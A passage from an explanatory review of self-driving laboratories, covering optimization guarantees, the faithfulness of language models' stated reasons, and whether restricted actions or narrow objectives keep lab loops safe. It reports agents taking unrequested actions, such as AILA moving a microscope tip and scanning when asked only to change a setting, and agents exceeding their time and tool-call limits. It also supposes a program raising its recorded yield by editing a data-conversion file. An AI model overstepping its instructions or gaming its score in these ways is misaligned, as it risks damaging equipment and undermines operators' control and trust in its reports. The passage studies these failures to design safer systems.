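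The theorem's limit on average regret may take a very long time to fall. With the chemist's starting standard deviation of 10 points and an error of 2 points, the limit after 20 runs is at least 31 points, which rules out very little. For a squared exponential kernel with d variables, Srinivas and colleagues give a growth rate for regret of √(n (log n)^(d+1)). With ten variables, as in the mobile robotic chemist's search, that rate divided by n keeps rising until about 60,000 experiments, and the robot ran 688. Real searches can do far better than the limit, but the evidence for that comes from past campaigns, not from the theorem.

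Laboratories also break the proof's assumptions. This version treats the yield surface as a random draw from a Gaussian process with a known kernel. In practice the program estimates the kernel from a handful of results, and a smooth kernel does not fit a product that suddenly decomposes above 95 °C. Srinivas and colleagues also cover surfaces that are not random draws, but these must still be smooth as measured by the kernel. The random-draw version also requires measurement errors to be independent and to follow a bell curve of known width. Palladium building up on a reactor wall makes the errors depend on one another, and the false readings in Section 9 do not follow such a curve.

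The guarantee applies only to this rule, and it no longer holds if a laboratory fixes the multiple at 1 or 2. In 2009, Srinivas and colleagues knew of no equally strong result for expected improvement, which BEAR used. Regret also depends only on the score, so the program with the biased score in Section 6 would have had almost no regret if it had stayed at 100 °C, where it made the least product.

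The proof does not extend to a language model that picks experiments by itself, because it relies on assumptions about a surrogate model, and this setup has none. A hybrid can keep some of the guarantee. Cissé and colleagues prove that their combination of a language model and an optimizer approaches ordinary Bayesian optimization in the long run, though their campaigns lasted only 150 experiments.

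### Twenty restarts from the same data

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same data can lead to different experiments. Yeow and colleagues measured this effect in the Liverpool trial, in which the chemists' catalyst beat the model's. After every batch of 16 mixtures, their software saved the whole campaign, including the results, instructions, reference files and hypotheses. This let them restart the model, GPT-5.1, 20 times from the same point. They did this at batch 1, with and without the ten reference files, and again at batch 24.

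| | Batch 1, no files | Batch 1, with files | Batch 24, with files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between restarts | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Restarts that proposed the later favourite | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Mixtures of that kind | 1 of 320 | 2 of 320 | 194 of 320 |

The distance compares the average mixture of one restart with that of another, and would be zero if they matched. The later favourite, which gave the best results in the first phase of the trial, combines one organic photocatalyst, ascorbic acid, the platinum salt and a surfactant called SDS. By batch 24 the model proposed this combination in every restart, so its strategy had become repeatable, although the exact mixtures still differed.

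Even the ingredients varied at batch 1. The model included SDS in at least one mixture in 14 of the 20 restarts with the files and in 4 without them. Some of the difference came from what the model happened to read. Without the files, it found the key paper on these photocatalysts in a quarter of the restarts, and in half of them it found a paper reporting that SDS harmed a similar system.

The batches that the robot ran were typical of the restarts, so an unlucky draw at either point does not explain why the model lost to the chemists. But each restart covered only one batch. In a full campaign, different mixtures produce different results, which influence the next choice, so 20 complete campaigns might have become less alike or more alike as the evidence grew.

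A laboratory that runs a model on its own computers can remove most of this randomness by making the model always pick the most likely next word. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) used this method with six open models, and all of them made the same choices when they answered its 1,264 questions a second time. A laboratory that rents a model over the internet may not have this option, and it can't rerun a model that the company has withdrawn.

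### Testing a stated reason

A language model can write reasons for choosing each experiment. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes a plausible explanation, which people find convincing, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers can't observe that process directly, so they test faithfulness indirectly, and the results vary between tasks and models.

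*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Suppose a model's stated reason for avoiding 100 °C is that the product decomposes there. The chemist adds a note that the product is stable up to 120 °C and asks again. If the explanation was faithful, the model should now be more likely to choose 100 °C. The paper concludes that models' explanations of their own answers help observers make such predictions.

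Rastogi's results are more mixed. The models chose among short profiles, such as descriptions of films, and named a fact missing from one they had rejected. Rastogi then added either that fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the rejected profile and had the models choose again. Three models choosing among four profiles switched to the edited profile more often when it included the missing fact. In cases where only one of the two additions led to a switch, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. There was no clear effect with three other models, or when the first three chose among six profiles.

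The strongest result was unrelated to the model's stated reason. With six options, adding an irrelevant sentence to a profile was more likely to make the model choose it if the model had complained about that profile than if it had not mentioned it. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was already in the profile. These were small models answering factual questions, so the figures may not apply to larger models choosing experiments.

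Gupta and colleagues found that their agents for choosing experiments did about as well with shuffled results as with true ones, so when such an agent cites the latest results as its reason, those results may have had little influence on the choice. In the Liverpool trial, some experiments did not match the reasons given for them. The model set out to compare four organic photocatalysts in its first batch, but it also changed the amounts of other ingredients, which spoiled the comparison. In a late batch it went back to 0.5 millilitres of platinum solution, although 1.25 millilitres had worked better at the lighting time then in use. Yeow and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited memory for text and a failed analysis tool.

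Testing a reason is harder when the choices aren't repeatable. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against drawing conclusions from a single run, and adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision. At batch 1, the Liverpool model left SDS out in 6 of 20 restarts with the same input. If a chemist removed one fact from the input and SDS disappeared, she couldn't tell from one rerun whether the fact had mattered. She might need 20 runs with it and 20 without.

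### What a readable reason is good for

A readable reason may still be more useful to a chemist than a list of length scales, because she can test it as a hypothesis whether or not it drove the choice. GPT-5.1's reasons for adding SDS in the restarts included stabilizing the electric charge on the photocatalyst particles. Adding SDS was a good choice, but this reason may be wrong. In later measurements without SDS, most of the signal came from particles about 43 nanometres across. With SDS, the typical size was about 8 micrometres, which looks more like clumping than a stable suspension.

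Written reasoning can also expose mistakes. The Liverpool model calculated its platinum doses as if the platinum salt were pure platinum, but the salt is only about 40% platinum. This error affected the whole campaign, and anyone who reads the calculation can find it. An ordinary optimizer would not have made the error, because it would only have varied the volume of the solution. But a person could make the same error when setting the optimizer's ranges, and it would not show up in the kernel parameters.

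Logged code can restore much of the traceability that a language model's random choices seem to remove. La Agente Óptima keeps audit logs and runs its optimizer as an ordinary program. If the logs include the random seed, someone can recompute each routine choice, even though the language model might set up the campaign differently next time.

The logs also have to record what the equipment did, whichever rule picks the experiments. The Liverpool robot dispensed nearly all its liquids accurately, but 40 of its 143 doses of powder were off by at least 0.2 milligrams, a full step in the design space. Yeow and colleagues gave the model both the requested and the dispensed amounts. Someone who tried to reconstruct the model's choices from the requested amounts alone would be missing part of the data it used.

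## What keeps a laboratory loop bounded: its actions or its objective

A log records what a laboratory did, but it can't stop the equipment from doing harm. Three features of the fixed loops in Sections 2 to 6 might prevent such harm. The program for the heated tube has a restricted action space, because it can set only temperatures and times within the chemist's ranges. It has a narrow objective, the yield. Its decision rule models nothing outside its variables, so it cannot take into account the chemist, the rest of the building or the switch that turns it off.

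Most fixed loops have all three features, so it is unclear from their record which one kept them safe. This matters when a language model takes over the planning, because it is trained on much more than the experiment and people use it partly because it can accept a broad goal. The restricted action space may then be the only one of the three features left.

### Four combinations of goal and actions

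A narrow goal is to increase one quantity or make one change, while an open goal leaves the system to decide which experiments would count as progress. A system with either kind of goal can have a restricted or wide range of actions.

*Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) describes AILA, a group of language-model agents that run an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a fine tip across it. AILA controls the microscope by writing and running Python code, so it has a wide choice of actions even when the request is small.

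*The Agentic AI Kerr Lab* (2026) describes AgentKerr, in which language models plan experiments on skyrmions, tiny whirls of magnetism, from a researcher's stated goal. A separate software layer keeps values, step sizes, waiting times and pulse durations within a fixed configuration. Its developers put the limits in that layer so that safety would not depend on a language model's uncertain output.

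| | Restricted actions | Wide actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow goal** | McMullen's reactor program: raise one score by adjusting temperature and time within set ranges | AILA: change one microscope setting, using code that can also move the tip |
| **Open goal** | AgentKerr: plan experiments from a researcher's goal, within fixed limits on the settings | Coscientist: plan a synthesis from a request in words, with web search, code and laboratory hardware |

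The table leaves out the decision rule, which can vary separately. In the dye-matching trial in Section 8, the goal was narrow and the robot accepted only four volumes, but Claude Opus 5 chose those volumes where a simplex algorithm might have. Whatever the model concluded, the worst it could do with the robot was mix the wrong colour. It could also write and run code, so its bounds included the lack of an internet connection as well as the robot's restricted inputs.

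### The argument from restricted actions

The case for relying on restricted actions has four premises:

1. The program affects the world only by requesting actions on a list.
2. Every action on the list is safe.
3. Safe actions stay safe in any order and combination.
4. The equipment carries out each request accurately.

If all four premises are true, the program can do no harm, whatever its objective and however much it knows. This is the argument's main attraction, because a chemist can inspect a list of actions without understanding the program that chooses from it. In practice, each premise can fail.

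The most familiar problem is that permitted actions can be dangerous in combination. Suppose the list for the heated tube includes heating it and closing the valve at its outlet. Both are routine, but heating a closed tube can burst it. With 20 permitted actions, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten, far too many to check one by one. A laboratory can instead write rules about the state of the equipment, such as refusing to heat while the valve is closed, though these rules cover only the hazards somebody thought of. RoBridge in Section 9 similarly rejects requests that don't fit the robot's current state. Chen and colleagues also recommend making safety constraints an explicit part of the decision problem and measuring how often a system violates them.

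In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), an agent running Claude Opus 5 submitted 28 mixtures to an instrument and interpreted the results. People had prepared the mixtures on a plate, and most were attempts to make a dye. Beforehand, a researcher approved the objective, the measurement method, the sample volume, the number of injections and the mixtures the agent could use. Software outside the model then checked each request, and it refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls.

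Eleven of the 12 were duplicates or scheduling conflicts, such as a request for a mixture that was already in the queue. In the other, the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had switched on its permission to act. It then posted a message asking for permission. None of the checks covered chemical hazards. Liu and colleagues describe them as "operational rather than chemical", and suggest adding a separate hazard assessment before anyone approves a campaign.

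Equipment can also be faulty. If the tube's thermometer reads 20 °C too low, a permitted request for 100 °C heats the mixture to 120 °C. AgentKerr operates the microscope by replaying a researcher's recorded mouse and keyboard input. If a window has moved, a permitted click may land on the wrong button, so the software also has to check what is on the screen.

The premise that a program acts only through its list of actions is the easiest to overlook, because the list usually leaves out the program's report. Suppose the program reports that 100 °C and 5 minutes work best, and a colleague tries those settings in a vessel 500 times larger. The large vessel loses heat more slowly than the thin tube the program used, so the reaction may speed up out of control. The report would then have led to a dangerous experiment, even though the program requested nothing dangerous itself. Even a program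 connected to no equipment can affect the world through people who act on its answers.

A list also has to stay the way people approved it. About 20 minutes after approving Liu and colleagues' campaign, the researcher asked for measurements of every mixture and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface could not amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. The agent did not make this change, and the campaign used only 20 injections, but a limit is weaker if someone can edit it outside the approval process.

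These failures are reasons to improve the checks, and most have practical remedies, such as a second thermometer or a rule about valves. Restricting the program's actions still has its main advantage, which is that an engineer can look for the gaps without predicting what the program will decide.

### The argument from a narrow objective

The other argument is that the program will not take harmful actions, because it takes only actions that it predicts will raise its score, and harmful actions do not raise it. A loop that optimizes the yield of one reaction would seem to gain nothing from money, influence or the laboratory's email.

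The argument's weak point is the claim that harmful actions do not raise the score. Some objectives are harmful in themselves. When Urbina and colleagues (2022) reversed the toxicity term in a molecule generator, the generator, whose objective was equally narrow, began to favour toxic compounds. An objective can also be a poor proxy, like the biased score in Section 6 that led the search to the temperature with the least product.

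A program can also pursue a harmless objective by harmful means. Suppose the chemist's program could run any command on the control computer and predict the consequences. It could raise the recorded yield by editing the file that converts light signals into percentages. It might raise the real yield by switching off the heater's safety cut-out, or by using up a reagent that another group needed. None of this requires a goal beyond the yield. The original program cannot do these things because it can only send the equipment a temperature and a time.

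The argument from a narrow objective therefore relies on an unstated assumption that the program's actions are restricted. The argument from restricted actions doesn't need a narrow objective. If the four premises about actions hold, the tube would still be safe even if the chemist told the program to find the lowest yield or use the most electricity.

The objective matters more where the restrictions on actions have gaps. For example, those restrictions don't cover the recipes a program reports, but a program that looks for a useful product is less likely to report a harmful recipe than one that looks for a harmful product. A narrow objective is also easier to audit, because people can check whether the program met it. An objective with an end point, such as stopping at a yield of 80%, gives a program less reason to keep acting than an instruction to maximize yield.

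### Decision rules with no wider model

A simplex running on a computer with an internet connection poses little online risk. It uses a few results to choose the next temperature and time, and no yield can make it send an email. To get around a limit on purpose, a program must represent the limit and predict how to avoid it, and a simplex can do neither. Part of this protection comes from restricting actions, though, since a simplex can output only settings.

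A decision rule without a wider model gives no protection against accidents. If yields keep rising with temperature, the simplex will select 100 °C even if the tube bursts at 95 °C, because pressure is not one of its variables. A language model might identify the danger from its training and refuse.

How far a laboratory can rely on such knowledge is uncertain. *LABSHIELD* (2026) reports tests of 33 models that can interpret both images and text, using laboratory situations based on United States workplace-safety guidelines. Models with explicit step-by-step reasoning were better at assessing serious risks. But good results on general multiple-choice safety questions were a poor guide to how safely a model would perform in a laboratory, so a laboratory would learn little from giving a model a written safety test before connecting it to a robot.

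### Safe Bayesian optimization

All of this assumes that people know where the safe limits are. If the chemist does not know at what temperature the tube becomes dangerous, she can set a low limit and perhaps miss the best conditions, or she can have the program start at temperatures known to be safe and raise them cautiously, which is the idea behind safe Bayesian optimization.

Sui and colleagues introduced the best-known method, SafeOpt, in 2015. Researchers have since used it or its variants to tune robots and adjust electrical stimulation of the brain, where a single bad setting could do damage. The original version keeps the objective itself above a minimum value. Later versions, including the one in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019), can optimize one quantity while keeping another within a limit.

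Suppose the tube is safe up to 10 bar and the reaction time is fixed at 5 minutes. The chemist knows that 60 °C is safe, and that the pressure never changes by more than 0.2 bar per degree. This maximum rate of change is called the Lipschitz constant, L. If u(x) is the highest pressure consistent with the results so far at a safe temperature x, the program may try a new temperature x′ only if:

u(x) + L |x − x′| ≤ 10

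The pressure must stay within the limit even if it rises as fast as it can between the two temperatures. The table assumes each reading could be wrong by up to 0.5 bar.

| Run | Measured pressure | Worst case 10 °C hotter | Worst case 20 °C hotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 5.0 bar | 7.5 bar | 9.5 bar |
| 80 °C | 7.0 bar | 9.5 bar | 11.5 bar |
| 90 °C | 8.5 bar | 11.0 bar | Outside the design space |

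After the first run, the program may go to 80 °C but not to 90 °C. The result at 80 °C allows it to go to 90 °C, and the search stops there. Even if the real pressure at 100 °C is a safe 9.8 bar, the program can't establish this from runs at lower temperatures. Repeating the run at 90 °C would not help, because an exact reading of 8.5 bar still gives a worst case of 10.5 bar at 100 °C. The chemist would miss the higher yield at 100 °C and 5 minutes.

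Within the safe region, SafeOpt considers experiments that might give the best result and experiments that might allow it to extend the region. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), it then runs whichever of these has the most uncertain result. SafeOpt may run a mediocre experiment at the edge of the region, which a search for yield alone would have no reason to do, because the result could extend the region to include better experiments.

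Such a method can at most aim for the best result in the largest region it can reach safely from its starting point, as *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains. That region may not contain the overall optimum. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) proposes a method that can reach the overall optimum, but it needs a set of safe starting experiments that meets stricter conditions.

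Before the first experiment, people also have to give SafeOpt the safety limit, at least one safe starting point, the Lipschitz constant and a kernel. A wrong Lipschitz constant can make the method dangerous or useless. If the chemist entered 0.1 bar per degree, the program would calculate a worst case of 9.5 bar at 100 °C after its first run and could go straight there, whatever the real pressure. If she entered 0.6, the worst case at 70 °C would be 11.5 bar, and the search would never leave 60 °C. In simulations, *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) found that setting the constant too high or too low led to poor exploration.

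The allowance for error is harder to get right than the example suggests. SafeOpt takes its upper and lower bounds from a Gaussian process, as the predicted value plus or minus β standard deviations. A commonly used formula for the multiple is:

βₜ = B + R √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

R describes the size of the measurement errors, and γ and δ have the same meanings as in Section 10. B is an upper limit on the norm of the unknown surface, a number that grows as the surface becomes larger and more irregular. A chemist may be able to estimate how fast pressure rises with temperature but would have little basis for choosing B.

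Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of had replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, which invalidates the guarantee. The original bounds can also be so cautious that the program never explores. They developed a version whose safety depends on the Lipschitz constant but not on B. This is an improvement because a chemist can at least discuss the Lipschitz constant in bar per degree.

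SafeOpt is best understood as a restriction on actions that loosens as evidence comes in. The program extends the range it may use, but it can't change the pressure limit or the rule for extending the range. SafeOpt protects only against hazards that an instrument measures, so a program that monitors only pressure would not detect a toxic vapour.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

Unlike SafeOpt, a language model may do more than it was asked to do. Mandal and colleagues gave AILA 100 tasks on a real atomic force microscope and ran each task three times with each of four language models. GPT-4o, the most successful, made errors in 29% of its 300 trials. Most were faults in the code it wrote, but in about 17 trials (5.7%) it did not keep to its instructions.

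The supplement to the preprint *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) includes a log in which the user asked only for a change of cantilever in the microscope's software. The agent changed the setting, but it also moved the tip towards the sample and ran a scan, then listed all three actions in its final message. Moving the tip without a reason risks damaging the tip or the sample.

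Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and suggest that agents may be acting from memory instead of following the request. AILA's standing instructions may also have contributed. These listed three steps for capturing an image: set the parameters, approach the surface if directed, and scan. The unrequested actions match the last two.

Mandal and colleagues partly restricted AILA's actions by withholding the documentation for operations they classed as critical, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, where a small coding error could seriously damage the instrument. This probably reduced the risk of the worst accidents. But approaching the surface was an ordinary operation that most tasks needed, so the restriction could not have stopped the sleepwalking. Withholding documentation is also weaker than removing a command, since a model may still produce the command,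 either from its training data or by guessing.

A person who approved each action would probably have caught the unrequested tip movement. Mandal and colleagues rejected this approach because waiting for people would slow the laboratory down. A faster option is to give the agent permissions for each task, so that a request to change a setting does not also let it control the tip.

All four models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, Johnson and Abshire (2026) tested newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on X-ray microscopes and a simulator. Both work for ZEISS, which makes the microscopes. Systems with a supervising agent and a worker exceeded their limits on time, model calls or tool calls more often than single agents. Johnson and Abshire link this to the earlier finding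 that agents may keep acting when a task is effectively complete. Single agents more often failed because they finished the task without using the expected tool, which may be harmless.

More recent models can carry out longer jobs. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) describes agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 that prepared the tip of a microscope that can image atoms. After human-guided training, they succeeded in two runs with no help beyond the opening instruction. When something unexpected happened, the agents sometimes adapted and sometimes failed to identify the problem, and in some cases they needed information or physical help from a person.

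These studies use different instruments and count different errors, so they can't show whether the rate of unrequested actions has fallen since GPT-4o. They do show that newer models can do more with the access they have. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review, treats the AILA results as evidence that access to a complete experimental workflow can advance faster than the ability to follow its instructions reliably. Johnson and Abshire respond by letting the model act only through a fixed set of tools and enforcing limits and refusals outside the model. This also made the work more reliable. The tools calculated movements and geometry more consistently than the model analysed images, since it wrote new code for each analysis.

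### Drexler, Bengio and King on bounds

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that very capable AI does not have to be a single agent with long-term goals. It could instead be a collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. An optimizer that any laboratory can use to tune a reaction is a modest example. But as with heating and valves, people can combine bounded services into something with a much wider reach. Drexler accepted that people could build open-ended agents, but argued that they would not need them to get most of the benefits of AI.

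In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose removing the goals instead. Their "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, but would not act or pursue goals of its own. It could suggest informative experiments to people. It could also serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another system's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

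A guardrail needs broad knowledge to recognize a dangerous combination that nobody listed, so using one is the opposite of relying on a program with no wider model. It might well have flagged the closed valve. But people would still act on its answers, so the problem of the reported recipe remains, and its protection would depend on how accurate its probabilities are. SafeOpt has a similar weakness even in the much simpler case of one pressure in one tube.

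King wants AI Scientists to become more general, but he warns that they could "connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions", automate error and concentrate scientific power. His concern about physical action fits the comparison of the two arguments above, because people can limit the connection between reasoning and equipment without making the reasoning narrower. He calls for rigorous evaluation, complete records, accountability and governance.

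Limiting what a program can do in the laboratory does not require limiting what it can propose. The Chan–Lam project combined wide-ranging proposals from GPT-5.4 with human control of the equipment. The usual objection to bounds like these is that they also prevent discoveries, but the examples in earlier sections come from limits on proposals. Adam could not generate the hypothesis that BCY1 regulates other enzymes, and an optimizer limited to copper, base, solvent and temperature would never have proposed TEMPO.

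Limiting a laboratory loop's actions still slows research, because people have to review the proposals, and some discoveries need equipment or conditions that nobody has yet judged safe. A laboratory can reduce the delay by approving limits for a whole campaign instead of each experiment. In Liu and colleagues' trial, the agent once worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 mixtures and analysing 16 results.

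A tighter limit on injections can speed up a search. Liu and colleagues replayed their stored measurements to the same agent under different injection limits. Under tighter limits, the agent typically measured the best mixture at around its seventh injection. In the one replay that allowed all 28 injections, the agent worked through the plate in order and only reached the best mixture at the 21st.
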